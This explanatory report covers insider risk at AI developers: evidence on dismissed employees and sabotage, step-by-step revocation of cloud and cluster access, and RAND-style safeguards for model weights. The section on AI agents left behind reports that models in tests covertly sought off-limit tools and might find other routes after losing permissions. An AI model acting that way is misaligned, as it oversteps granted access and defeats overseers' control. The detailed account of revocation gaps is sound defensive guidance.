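Companies also have reasons to keep incidents quiet. Customers learn from a prosecution that an employee got past the company's controls, and the company may have to hand over internal records. The Justice Department's computer crime section, which helped prosecute Lu and the Akhters, has won convictions of about 180 people since 2020 for all kinds of cyber and intellectual property crime. Other prosecutors bring such cases too, but the total is small for a country with millions of businesses. Cases also take years to reach a verdict. Lu did the damage in 2019 and a jury convicted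 him in 2025, so collections built on court records lag well behind current technology.

The studies also lack a count of harmless departures. American employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so tens of millions lost their jobs during the seven years from which Keeney and colleagues drew their 29 former employees. Most people who lost their jobs had no access worth abusing. A useful comparison would include only those who had privileged access, and nobody seems to have counted them.

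Without that count, even the finding about grievances is hard to use. Suppose one in 1,000 dismissed administrators sabotages the company, and 85 percent of saboteurs have a grievance. If half of all dismissed administrators also have one, the chance that an aggrieved administrator commits sabotage is 0.85 × 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0017, or 1.7 in 1,000. For the others it is 0.3 in 1,000. On these numbers, aggrieved administrators are nearly six times as likely as the others to commit sabotage, but more than 998 in 1,000 of them don't.

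Now suppose that 85 percent of all dismissed administrators feel aggrieved, which is plausible. Saboteurs would then be no more likely to feel aggrieved than other dismissed administrators, and knowing that someone has a grievance would not help predict sabotage. The one-in-1,000 rate and the share of dismissed administrators with grievances are both hypothetical. The real figures cannot be calculated from the case collections, because they include only people who did harm.

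Executives are rare in these samples. The sabotage study consists mostly of system administrators, programmers and engineers, and none of the four prosecutions involved a senior leader. The samples are therefore more informative about an AI company's head of infrastructure, or the engineers who follow a departing leader, than about its chief executive. An executive would probably have to act through loyal subordinates, and the people in these samples mostly acted alone, so the samples provide little evidence about that risk.

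### Does a harsh dismissal make harm more likely?

If grievances lead to sabotage, a company that humiliates departing employees adds to its own risk. *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) develops this idea using CERT's sabotage cases. In its model, an employee who expects something, such as a promotion or freedom to use the systems as they like, and does not get it grows resentful and starts to behave badly. Managers respond with a sanction, which may deepen the resentment, and the employee may start to plan an attack. The paper suggests that an offer of help, such as counselling, can sometimes interrupt this cycle where punishment would speed it up.

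That model comes from cases that ended in sabotage, so it cannot show how often the same sequence ends without it. Research on fairness at work is more useful here because it includes people who did no harm. *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (Lind, Greenberg and colleagues, 2000) reports interviews with 996 people who had recently been fired or laid off. Whether they brought a wrongful-termination claim was strongly related to how fairly they felt the employer had treated them at termination, and less strongly to how much they expected to win. *Why It's So Hard to Be Fair* (Brockner, 2006) reports that, in that research, 1 percent of those who felt very fairly treated brought a claim, compared with 17 percent of those who felt unfairly treated.

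Suing is lawful, and many people who would sue an employer would never delete its database. Some of those who felt unfairly treated had probably also been wrongfully dismissed, and more considerate treatment would not have changed that. Still, the study is good evidence that how an employer handles the final conversation affects how resentful people feel afterward.

Greenberg had earlier measured theft itself in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990). A manufacturer temporarily cut pay by 15 percent at two of its plants. Managers at one plant explained the reasons at length and expressed regret, while those at the other gave a short, unsympathetic announcement. Theft rose at both plants compared with a third where pay stayed the same, but it rose less where managers had explained the cut at length. This is the closest thing to an experiment on the question, but it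 involved only three plants, the workers kept their jobs, and the stolen goods were presumably worth much less than a frontier model.

Evidence that supportive management deters insiders from misusing computers is thinner. Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016), in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, surveyed a small group of organisations that run insider-threat programmes. Those that gave their staff more support reported fewer insider incidents. Support may prevent incidents, but organisations may also become suspicious and controlling after an incident, or well-run organisations may be better at both supporting staff and preventing incidents. The sample is too small to separate these explanations.

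Supportive management often includes advance notice, which gives the person time to absorb the news, hand over work and say goodbye. It also gives someone who intends to steal time to do it, and the thieves CERT studied tended to act during this period. The Akhters needed only about an hour after their dismissal, and two weeks' notice with their accounts open would have given them far more time. Close monitoring during the notice period would only partly help, because most of the saboteurs in Claycomb and colleagues' sample did nothing malicious until the last day.

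A company can avoid much of this conflict by treating notice and access separately. It can give someone a full explanation, several months' pay and a chance to appeal while closing their privileged accounts before the conversation ends. Lind and colleagues' findings concern how people feel treated, and few people need to keep administrator rights over a training cluster to feel respected. Losing every login in the middle of a meeting is still an insult, and being escorted out by a guard makes it worse. But the insult is fairly small, and managers can soften it by explaining that the same rule applies to everyone who leaves, including managers.

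By contrast, Eaton's 2018 reorganisation gave Lu a reason for resentment and left him with enough access to act on it for another year. Companies demote people much more readily than they dismiss them, and a demotion may not prompt anyone to review which systems the person can still change. When a senior engineer loses a power struggle but stays, that review may matter more than any exit procedure.

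Treating a departing employee well also affects the colleagues who stay. They see how the company behaves, and they would notice if the person asked them for a file or a password. But good treatment does not replace closing accounts. Ramesh had chosen to leave Cisco and had no known grievance, so there is no reason to think better treatment would have stopped him.

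## How is access cut off, and where does it fail?

Cutting off most employees takes little more than closing one account, but cutting off the head of infrastructure in the earlier example takes many steps. That person holds credentials for many systems, most of which do not check with the central login at each use. Some access ends within seconds, some ends when it expires, and the rest lasts until a colleague remembers to revoke it.

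### What the standards require

The usual American reference is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must follow it, and many private companies adopt parts of it. Open Security Architecture's *PS-04 Personnel Termination* reproduces its rule on departures, PS-4. When someone leaves, the organisation must disable their access within a set period, revoke their credentials, hold an exit interview that covers information security, and recover its property. It must also keep its own access to whatever the person controlled, which is hard if only the head of infrastructure knows a master password.

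NIST's termination control, PS-4, lets each organisation choose how soon it must disable access after someone's employment ends. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, sets a limit of four hours for systems of moderate sensitivity, according to Cloudaware's *PS-4 Personnel Termination*. The limit is one hour for clouds that hold defence data, according to myctrl.tools' *PS-4 Personnel Termination*. TAMU-CC's *PS-4 Personnel Termination* allows the Texas university 72 hours, unless a supervisor or the personnel department orders something faster. NIST did not change PS-4 in its August 2025 update, and FedRAMP proposed no change to it for its 2026 rules.

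NIST's account management rule, AC-2, is more useful for someone with dozens of accounts. It requires organisations to put named managers in charge of accounts and to tell them, within a set time, when a user leaves, changes jobs or no longer needs access. It also requires a process for changing a shared password whenever someone leaves the group that uses it. Because AC-2 covers transfers, it would have called for a review of Davis Lu's access at Eaton when his responsibilities shrank.

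An optional addition to AC-2 sets a deadline for disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals, such as people for whom there is reliable evidence that they intend to misuse their access. Losing a boardroom vote is not evidence of such intent, so a company that wants to close a defeated executive's accounts immediately has a stronger basis for doing so under a rule that covers everyone who leaves.

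Several departments have to work together to cut off access. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, from the CERT researchers whose case files appeared earlier, divides the work in a termination checklist. HR handles the paperwork and notifies the people who need to know, the manager arranges the exit interview, physical security collects badges and keys, and IT closes accounts. The checklist should state who does each task, who verifies it and when it is due.

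Timing the access cutoff to the dismissal meeting can be a mistake, because people sometimes find out earlier. The CERT guide describes an administrative assistant who saw a newspaper advertisement for a job that looked like her own, with her manager's contact details. The business owner's wife told her that the job was at another company. That Sunday night, although nobody had dismissed her, the assistant went into the office and deleted the company's data, which had no backups.

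### The central login and open sessions

Suppose the company's staff sign in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, which checks a person's identity once on behalf of many applications. When the head of infrastructure signs in on a laptop, Entra issues two digital passes. An access token opens an application and lasts one hour by default, according to Microsoft. The laptop uses the second pass, a refresh token, to get the next access token without the user entering a password again. The refresh token lasts 90 days by default, or 24 hours for some web applications, and Microsoft replaces it at every use, so a laptop in regular use can stay signed in for months.

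Disabling the account stops Entra from issuing new tokens, but an application may keep accepting an access token it has already received. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) says administrators can revoke refresh tokens but must wait for access tokens to expire. Microsoft tells administrators to disable the user, revoke the refresh tokens and then disable the person's registered devices. If the company also keeps an older directory on its own servers, the administrator starts there and changes the password twice to guard against reuse of a stolen credential while the change spreads between servers.

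The administrator on duty may not have permission to cut off access. Microsoft lets user administrators disable ordinary accounts, but disabling an administrator's account requires a more powerful role. At least one person who does not report to the head of infrastructure also needs that role, and should have practised using it.

A newer mechanism, continuous access evaluation, cuts off access sooner. When an administrator disables an account, Entra notifies participating applications, which then reject the account's tokens before they expire. Microsoft aims for near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. The first version focused on email, Teams chat and shared files. Azure DevOps, where companies keep source code, added support more recently. Wong (2025), a Microsoft product manager, wrote that users could previously keep access to Azure DevOps for up to an hour after a company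 disabled their accounts, and that all customers would have the new system by mid-December 2025.

Microsoft lets tokens for participating applications last up to 28 hours because those applications can refuse a token early. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) compares this with the normal 60 to 90 minutes and cautions that longer lifetimes are not necessarily good. The longer lifetime does little harm if the application receives the notice to refuse a token, but if it misses the notice, the token can keep working for much longer than a normal one.

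The mechanism also has gaps. It does not support guest accounts, which companies often give to partners' staff. Someone editing a document with colleagues may keep access to it until they close it. If an administrator only removes the person from a group, the change can take up to a day to reach every service. Revoking the person's sessions directly avoids this delay. Microsoft also tried shortening the lifetime of all tokens, but found that this made services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

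Many browser applications keep their own sessions. After Entra authenticates the user, the application issues a cookie that Entra cannot revoke, and it may not check with Entra again while the cookie is valid. A dashboard that engineers built years ago to monitor training runs might well work this way. If an application supports automatic deprovisioning, the defender sets that up. It deletes or deactivates the person's account in the application and typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes. Otherwise, someone has to open a ticket and remove the account by hand.

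### Devices and badges

Disabling a laptop in the company's directory does not erase the files on it. Microsoft's management software can wipe a device remotely, but only when the device is online, and the data can't be recovered afterwards, so a wipe might destroy evidence of what the person copied. Collecting the laptop during the meeting avoids both problems, and would have prevented the USB copying in the Akhter case. For high-risk departures, the Interagency Security Committee wants all equipment back within an hour. That is much harder with a remote employee, so the committee advises that the company may need to cut access just as it gives the news.

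The help desk also has to know when someone's access is being cut off. The committee describes a government employee who, in July 2022, used authorised access to download and delete security files on a stand-alone network. While on administrative leave, the employee asked for an exemption from the username and password requirement, and staff refused. A technician who hadn't heard about the case might have agreed.

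The company cancels the person's badge in the door system, so getting the card back matters less. The CERT guide also recommends telling all staff that the person no longer works there, without giving a reason, and asking them not to share confidential information with that person. Otherwise a colleague may hold a door open or answer a technical question in good faith.

### Cloud and cluster credentials

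If the training cluster runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), engineers take on a role, a set of permissions they hold for a limited session. Revoking the role's sessions is separate from closing the central login, and the steps of the AWS procedure must be done in the right order.

AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* starts with a deny policy, a rule that overrides the permissions a person already has. Once an administrator adds the person's identifier to the policy, that person can no longer use any role it covers, even mid-session. The administrator then removes the person's permissions, disables their account at the identity provider, deletes their open session in the AWS portal and disables their AWS user.

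If an administrator disables the user first, the user can keep taking on new roles through an open portal session until an administrator removes their permissions. Once the user is disabled, AWS's console also no longer offers a way to end that session, so the administrator has to re-enable the user, end the session and disable the user again. The deny policy must stay in place for at least 12 hours because companies can extend role sessions from the default of one hour to as long as 12, according to AWS.

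The company has to write the deny policy in advance, as AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* explains. Without one, an administrator can revoke all of a role's existing sessions, but AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that this affects everyone using the role. AWS's *Revoke user access*, a newer version of the procedure, adds a step for roles that a company assigns through a separate access manager, which an old checklist would not include.

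Every AWS account has a root user with sweeping control, and AWS does not let anyone change that user's permissions. The defender has to replace its password and its second login factor instead, which is easier if no single employee held both.

Access is harder to cut off inside the cluster. Many companies schedule work across their machines with Kubernetes, an open-source system that has no built-in list of users. It accepts anyone who logs in through one of its configured methods. One method is a client certificate, a file that proves its holder's identity. According to Kubernetes' *Hardening Guide*, administrators cannot revoke an individual certificate, so it works until it expires, and the cluster keeps no permanent record of the certificates it has issued.

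To cancel one certificate early, the company has to replace the key that signs all of them, which can disrupt the cluster. It may hesitate to do that on the day of a dismissal if an expensive training run is under way. Until it replaces the key, it can block the dismissed person's network route to the cluster.

The long-term fix is to stop giving people certificates. Kubernetes recommends that staff sign in through an outside identity provider whose tokens expire quickly. Tenable's *3.1.1 Client certificate authentication should not be used for users*, a security benchmark, gives the same advice because a company cannot revoke a certificate when its user leaves. The company cannot disable certificate authentication entirely, because the cluster's own components still need it to authenticate to each other.

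### Shared secrets, service accounts and running jobs

Closing a person's account does not change the shared passwords that person knows. When a privileged user leaves, the CERT guide recommends changing the passwords for all shared, service and test accounts, for network equipment such as routers, and for the gateway machines that administrators use to reach protected systems. If the person leaving is a head of infrastructure, this could take a small team most of a day.

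The guide also describes cases where organisations left former employees' accounts open. One organisation dismissed its director of information technology but did not close his administrative account. About a month later, he used it to delete roughly 1,000 files from the organisation's web server, which an outside company hosted in another state. In another case, a systems administrator reported a security flaw and resigned after managers ignored it. Six months later, the administrator used an email account that was still open to tell 5,600 customers about the flaw. The messages crashed the company's servers, and the company went out of business soon afterwards.

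Service accounts need more care, because switching one off can stop whatever depends on it. If the head of infrastructure created the account that saves checkpoints, deleting it could stop checkpoints from being saved. The defender first finds out what the account does and gives it a new owner, then issues new credentials and cancels the old ones. On Kubernetes, the older kind of service account token does not expire and works until someone deletes the account. Anyone who can read the secrets stored in the same part of the cluster can see the token, and a head of infrastructure can probably read all of them. The newer kind expires, but nobody can revoke it before then, so Kubernetes recommends a short lifetime.

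Training runs and scheduled tasks also continue after the person who started them leaves. The company usually wants them to, since stopping a training run wastes computing time. But a nightly task may send data to a location that only the departed employee can explain. A colleague should list every job the person started or scheduled, read the code and check where the output goes. A company with a central way to halt jobs, as OpenAI now has, can pause the unexplained ones while somebody investigates.

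Review will not catch everything. The CERT guide reports that a programmer on a performance plan at a financial institution planted code that deleted or altered 50,000 financial records. The company did not know about the code when it dismissed him. It restored the records from backups, which also showed who had written the code. The guide advises assigning backup and recovery to different administrators and having two people manage the encryption keys, so that the company can still read its backups if the person who made them leaves. This also helps meet the PS-4 requirement that the organisation keep access to its own systems.

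### Accounts at partners

The head of infrastructure probably has some access that the AI company does not control. The cloud partner may have issued them a login for its support desk and put them on the list of approved visitors at its data centre. The partner's staff may also recognise their voice and act on a request made by phone. Only the partner can end this access, so the AI company has to ask it to do so and then check that it has.

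The Interagency Security Committee recommends keeping a contact list for adverse departures, with messages that lawyers and HR have approved in advance. Each message asks the contact to do something specific, such as disable a badge or revoke a system login. The committee also recommends asking for written confirmation when a contractor's employee loses access. Asking partners for the same confirmation would help during a leadership dispute at an AI developer, which should assume an account is still open until the partner confirms otherwise.

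The head of infrastructure may also have given a supplier access to the company's own cloud account. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* explains that these access sessions expire after an approved period, and that either an administrator or the person who initiated the request can end them early. If the head of infrastructure is dismissed, a colleague should review those approvals and end any that nobody else can justify.

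### A dismissal at noon

Suppose the company dismisses the head of infrastructure at a 12:00 meeting. A deputy from another team, who has the necessary permissions and a tested deny policy, starts cutting off access as the meeting begins. The head's devices received new tokens at 11:59, just after the head opened a 12-hour cloud session, the longest allowed. All clock times below are assumed, but those up to 12:59 are calculated from published time periods.

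| Assumed time | What has ended | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | New logins; cloud roles under the deny policy; the building badge | Email, chat, files and other open applications; everything outside the central login |
| 12:15 | Email, chat and most shared files | Applications that accept one-hour tokens or run their own sessions |
| 12:40 | Applications with automatic deprovisioning | Applications that need removal by hand |
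| 12:59 | The last ordinary access tokens | Client certificates, shared passwords and service accounts |
| 17:00 | Shared passwords and service account credentials on the company's list | Certificates, if the company has not replaced the signing authority; slow partners' accounts |
| Later days or weeks | Forgotten accounts, as colleagues find them | Whatever nobody has found |

The company partly decides which row an asset falls into. If the checkpoints sit in cloud storage that the deny policy covers, the person loses access to the company's most valuable asset at noon. If engineers reach the same checkpoints through a cluster that accepts client certificates, the person's access could last through the afternoon.

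A mistake in this sequence can leave the person with access. If the deputy disabled the central login but forgot the deny policy, the open cloud session could last until 23:59. If the deputy only removed the person from a group in Entra, email and files might stay open to them until noon the next day.

Even when everything works, access may continue for 15 minutes in email and files and for an hour in some other applications. The Akhter deletions began within about six minutes. The university's version of PS-4 notes that organisations sometimes consider disabling accounts before telling the person, and starting at 11:00 would let all the one-hour tokens expire by noon. But a head of infrastructure who suddenly can't log in will work out what is happening, perhaps while sitting beside a colleague's unlocked machine. For most companies, the better compromise seems to be starting when the meeting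 starts, with the person's laptop outside the room. If there is real evidence that the person intends harm, cutting access earlier is worth the awkwardness.

### Why the list matters more than speed

Most of the effort in that timeline goes into revoking access the company already knows about a few minutes sooner. A rough calculation suggests that unknown access is the larger problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the head of infrastructure has 60 working credentials, and that the company has 50 of them on a list while the other ten stay open for 30 days. Closing the 50 known credentials in five minutes instead of an hour removes about 46 credential-hours of exposure (50 × 55 ÷ 60). The ten unknown ones add up to 7,200 credential-hours (10 × 30 × 24), and finding one of them on the first day would remove about 700.

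An hour of access is probably more dangerous right after a dismissal than three weeks later. But it would have to be more than a hundred times as dangerous to make up the difference in this example, and Nagaraju and Ramesh did their damage months after leaving their jobs. Speed should take priority for the few credentials that reach weights, backups or other people's permissions, but for everything else, a complete list of credentials matters more than a fast response.

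The CERT guide tells organisations to track every account assigned to each person and to audit the accounts on every system. Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, guidance from an industry body for leading AI developers, likewise calls for accurate and up-to-date records of employees' credentials and permissions. It also advises firms to avoid credentials that never change, which leaves fewer to find when someone's access is cut off. These are the member companies' recommendations and do not show how complete any company's records are.

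On Kubernetes, making the list means checking every login method separately, and the list will omit certificates unless someone recorded each one when issuing it. In many companies the head of infrastructure would maintain the list, which is a problem if that person is involved in the dispute. NIST's optional additions to AC-2 include automatically recording the creation, change or removal of any account. If those records go to a system that the head of infrastructure cannot edit, the security team can check the list against them.

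Activity logs help find accounts missing from the list. The CERT guide recommends reviewing at least 30 days of a person's activity before and after departure, and 90 days where the data exists. The review is mainly meant to find stolen data, but it also shows which accounts the person was using. It will not reveal an account that stayed idle throughout that period.

According to Jasmine Wang, OpenAI's IT department knew about her leftover mailbox access but did not remove it. A list of remaining access is useful only if someone acts on it, so a regular review would help only if someone has to explain each entry that remains.

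### When a whole team leaves

If the head of infrastructure leaves with the six engineers who run the cluster, the deputy has to close seven people's accounts without help from the colleagues who could explain the service accounts. Everyone on the partner's contact list may have left too. At least two people outside the team therefore need the permissions and instructions to cut off access, and the partner needs a contact in another department.

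Some disruptive measures are easier to justify when seven people leave at once. Ending every session of a shared cloud role is disruptive when one engineer leaves, but sensible when everyone who uses the role has gone. The company can also replace the cluster's certificate authority once for all seven. The deputy could edit the team's group membership quickly, but the change would be slow to take effect, so the deputy should run the full procedure for each person. AWS recommends automating most of that procedure, which makes much more sense for seven people than for one.

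Staggered departures, like those at Thinking Machines Lab, are harder to handle. If seven people leave over a week, the company can change the shared passwords after each departure, up to seven times, or change them once at the end, which leaves the first person with working passwords for most of the week. Changing only the passwords that give the most access each time is a reasonable compromise.

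If only part of the team has left, closing the remaining members' accounts on suspicion could drive them out too. The company can instead remove permissions that nobody needs for current work and explain that it does so after every major departure. NIST's rule supports this because it calls for notice when a person's need for access changes, even if the person stays.

### AI agents left behind

A departing engineer may also leave behind AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with little supervision. An agent might monitor training runs and restart failed machines, or edit code overnight. Someone has to give it permission to do this, and what happens to its access when that person leaves depends on how they granted it.

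If an AI agent uses an engineer's login, it loses access when the engineer does, with the same delays. The company may then discover that something important has stopped. If the agent has its own service account, it keeps its access after the engineer leaves and keeps following the engineer's last instructions, while alerts about its behaviour may go to a mailbox that nobody reads. An agent can also do far more than a person in the hour before a token expires.

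Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that organisations should treat AI models with authorised access as potential insiders. They focus on models in US government work that act against their deployers' wishes, rather than agents whose creators have left. They point out that most insider-risk programmes define an insider as a person and so may not cover AI models. They want clear procedures for containing a model and revoking its authority when it misbehaves. A company could use similar procedures when an agent's owner leaves.

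In an organisation like the US military, the number of agents can grow quickly. Pistillo and colleagues report that its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users, and that agents created there by personnel may work with some of the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. Personnel change posts constantly, and unless each agent has a recorded owner, nobody will know which ones to review when someone does.

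Revoking an agent's credentials may not be enough, because an agent that loses one permission might look for another way to finish its task. Pistillo and colleagues report that researchers have seen models covertly try to reach tools that were off limits, but caution that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to real use. It is safer to stop the agent first, then revoke its credentials, and only then decide whether a new owner should restart it. The defender should also check for any other agents, scheduled tasks or access keys the agent created, since these may not appear under the departed employee's name.

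Before anyone leaves, the company can assign every agent a named owner and a deputy owner, give it separate credentials that expire within days, and suspend it if neither owner renews them. A forgotten agent would then stop automatically, though a useful one would occasionally be stopped too. There is little public evidence yet of harm from agents that kept running after their owners left, so the argument for these measures is based on the harm that forgotten service accounts have already allowed.

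## What limits an insider whose access still works?

Even a well-run lockout leaves some logins working for minutes and others for weeks. A company can prepare for this, without knowing who is about to leave, by limiting what any working login can do. It can keep fewer copies of its weights, give fewer people access to them and require a second person's approval. It can also cap how fast data leaves, encrypt the weights while they are in use, and keep logs and backups that no single administrator controls.

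### RAND's security levels

Most discussion of these safeguards uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, from amateurs with up to $1,000 to state operations with up to $1 billion. It defined a security level (SL) to match each grade, so a company at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attack. It also listed the minimum measures it thought each level needed.

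OC3 covers two kinds of attacker. One is a criminal group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million but start with no access. The other is an insider with far fewer resources but significant access, such as a senior researcher. RAND groups them because stopping either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures for both, but SL2 leaves insiders out, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

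A head of infrastructure who leaves with six engineers has an insider's access and much of the criminal group's expertise. RAND has no category for that combination, so SL3 may be too low to protect against a walkout.

Each level adds to the one below it. These are the measures that matter most for insiders.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where weights are | A few central stores that nobody can read directly | Protected systems, physically separate from everything else | A network with no outside connection, or special hardware that cannot output the weights |
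| Approval | Two people for changes to sensitive code; a security review before sensitive actions | Also a wait of about 24 hours before changes to the code that guards the weights | Also several people for any data that leaves the isolated network; nobody works alone |
| Data leaving | For researchers running their own code, under 1 percent of the weights' size a year | About 5 percent a year across all connections, enforced by hardware | At most 50 GB a month from the isolated network |
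| Logs | Staff and software look for unusual activity | Hardware prevents anyone from editing them | As SL4 |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

These benchmarks are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, two of them specialists in insider threats. The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND did not test the measures against real insiders, and it warns against treating the levels as a standard.

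RAND's scale covered only theft, and *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in models, proposes matching levels of protection against tampering. An essay by people behind the RAND report, published by the American think tank IFP, calls for a national sprint to reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists protection against insiders among the group's aims.

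In March 2026 the task force published a first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written as a set of additions to NIST's catalogue of safeguards. It covers research secrets as well as weights, and sabotage and loss of access as well as theft. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and processors. A company that expects a boardroom fight next month can't put those in place in time, but it can reduce the number of copies of the weights and introduce approval rules.

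The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. That rating is probably too high for insider threats, since Anthropic said in February 2026 that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

At SL2, a company may have untracked copies of its weights as long as it searches for and protects them. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a few central places, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service, and researchers cannot simply make another copy. A defender also has fewer systems to check after a dismissal.

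Researchers still need to work with the weights, and RAND suggests three ways to let them do so without giving them a copy. The first is a service that accepts data, runs the model and returns only the results. Security staff have to review this service carefully, because one that reveals very little each time can reveal the whole model over many uses. The second is a sealed server that runs whatever code a researcher uploads but limits how much output it returns. The third is a guarded room of computers with no network connection, and nobody may carry a storage device in or out.

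Under RAND's tightest limit on staff access, only 20 people can copy the weights. At the imaginary company, the head of infrastructure and six engineers could make up about a third of that group. Giving fewer people access limits how many could do harm, but it also makes the company depend more on each person who still has it.

Keeping fewer copies of the weights makes theft harder and deletion easier. Someone who can reach all three central stores could delete every working copy in one afternoon, so a company that centralises its weights needs better backups than one that keeps copies in many places.

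### A second person's approval

Under two-party authorisation, a sensitive action needs a second person's approval. The head of infrastructure, for example, cannot copy a checkpoint until a colleague agrees. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such a rule for security-critical tasks because it catches careless errors as well as malicious acts. NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the approvers so that the same two people do not get used to approving each other's requests.

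RAND warns that the rule fails if the software enforcing it has an override, or if someone can reach the same files by another route. In the imaginary company, the head of infrastructure can change everyone's permissions, and so could appoint a friendly approver or switch the rule off. Someone outside the infrastructure team therefore has to control the rule. Thiergart and colleagues go further and require at least one specially vetted custodian to take part in any operation on the weights.

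A compulsory delay before changes take effect also helps. RAND proposed the 24-hour wait at SL4 because an attacker who controlled two employees' devices could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. The wait is also useful in a dismissal. If the head of infrastructure proposes a change at 11:59 a.m. and loses the job at noon, the change can't take effect until 11:59 a.m. the next day. By then, the company should have closed most of the accounts it knows about, and a colleague can reject the change.

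Two-party rules work well against one person acting alone, who has to persuade or deceive a colleague and risks being reported. They are weaker when the request looks legitimate. A chief executive whose removal has not been announced, for example, could mislead two honest engineers as easily as one.

### How fast can a model leave?

A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. Copying that file would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

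An egress limit keeps the connection slow. An insider with an hour of leftover access could copy the model four times on the fast connection. On the slow one, they would get only 450 MB, less than 0.05 percent of the model.

However, 93 days overestimates how long a thief would need. Models still work fairly well when each parameter is compressed to half a byte, which cuts the time to 46 days. Part of a model may also be useful alone, since many models consist of separate groups of parameters called experts. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the amount worth stealing is at most a tenth of the file. Copying a tenth would take about nine days, and someone who has spent a month planning to leave has had that long.

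| Connection | Whole file (1 TB) | A tenth of it (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| SL4 limit of 5 percent a year (about 13 kilobits a second) | 20 years | 2 years |

The SL4 limit is about 80 times slower than the 1-megabit connection. It also caps the total, so it still works when many people act together.

Personal quotas are less effective against a group. RAND suggests that approved researchers on the sealed server could each receive 1 GB of output a month, with quotas for perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to take out a 1 TB model, seven would need 12 years, and all 50 would need 20 months, or two months if a tenth of the file is enough. Together, the 50 quotas would allow 60 percent of the model to leave each year, above the 1 percent total that RAND suggests for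 the same server. A company with a model of this size would have to enforce the total and give each researcher much less.

A limit's strength also depends on who can remove it. A head of infrastructure can lift a software limit from a keyboard, but raising a limit set by a cable's capacity requires physically replacing the cable. For SL4, RAND therefore recommends guards and electronic checks to stop any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval, as well as a ban on phones and USB sticks nearby.

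Egress limits suit some uses of a model better than others. A public service that holds 100,000 conversations at once and sends each user 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, needs a connection of 160 megabits a second. That connection could carry the whole 1 TB file in about 14 hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and hardly a hindrance to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

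Both camps may be right about different systems. Thiergart and colleagues design their limits for models that a company uses internally for AI research, where most of the data can stay inside. They suggest discarding the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves, or sending out only an experiment plan for a weaker model to run elsewhere. They have not yet chosen a number for the limit, and they note that the approach works only while models are much larger than the outputs people need.

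Limits on transfer speed do not protect knowledge. A 3,000-character description of a training technique crosses even a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about a fortieth of a second.

### Encryption, logs and backups

Companies usually encrypt stored weights, but the processor has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who administers the machine may be able to read them then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using a sealed area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which creates the decryption key and never releases it. This area runs only code that the company has checked and digitally signed, and that code outputs only the model's answers. The head of infrastructure could still switch the machine off but could not read the weights.

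RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing in 2024, though the technology for AI processors was not yet ready for full use. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most for AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. RAND knew of no such module in 2024.

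Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's main processor for part of their protection, and that commercial designs do not claim to withstand physical attack. Existing systems also cannot stop someone from combining approved operations in a way that leaks data. The most important limit on insiders may be who can sign code. An engineer who can sign code alone can approve a program that outputs the weights, so signing should also require a second person.

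Logs can deter insiders who know about them and help a company find out afterwards whether someone copied its weights, but they don't directly stop anyone. An administrator who can delete the logs can remove both benefits. For SL4, RAND suggests sending logs through a one-way link to a separate network, so that the monitored systems can add entries but cannot change existing ones.

Backups help a company recover from sabotage if it keeps them long enough. If it stores checkpoints for 30 days and discovers that someone altered the model 40 days ago, every backup will contain the alteration. RAND recommends keeping a read-only reference copy of the software that protects the weights and regularly comparing it with the software in use. It notes that companies could extend this to the rest of the system. The Frontier Model Forum wants backups that allow quick recovery from tampering as well as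 loss. But each backup of the weights is another copy that someone could steal, so it needs the same encryption and approval rules as the original.

| Safeguard | Harms it limits | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Few central copies | Copying | Deletion becomes easier |
| Few authorised people | Copying, sabotage, some misuse | The company depends more on each of them |
| Two-party authorisation | Copying, sabotage | Two people who agree; a holder who refuses to approve |
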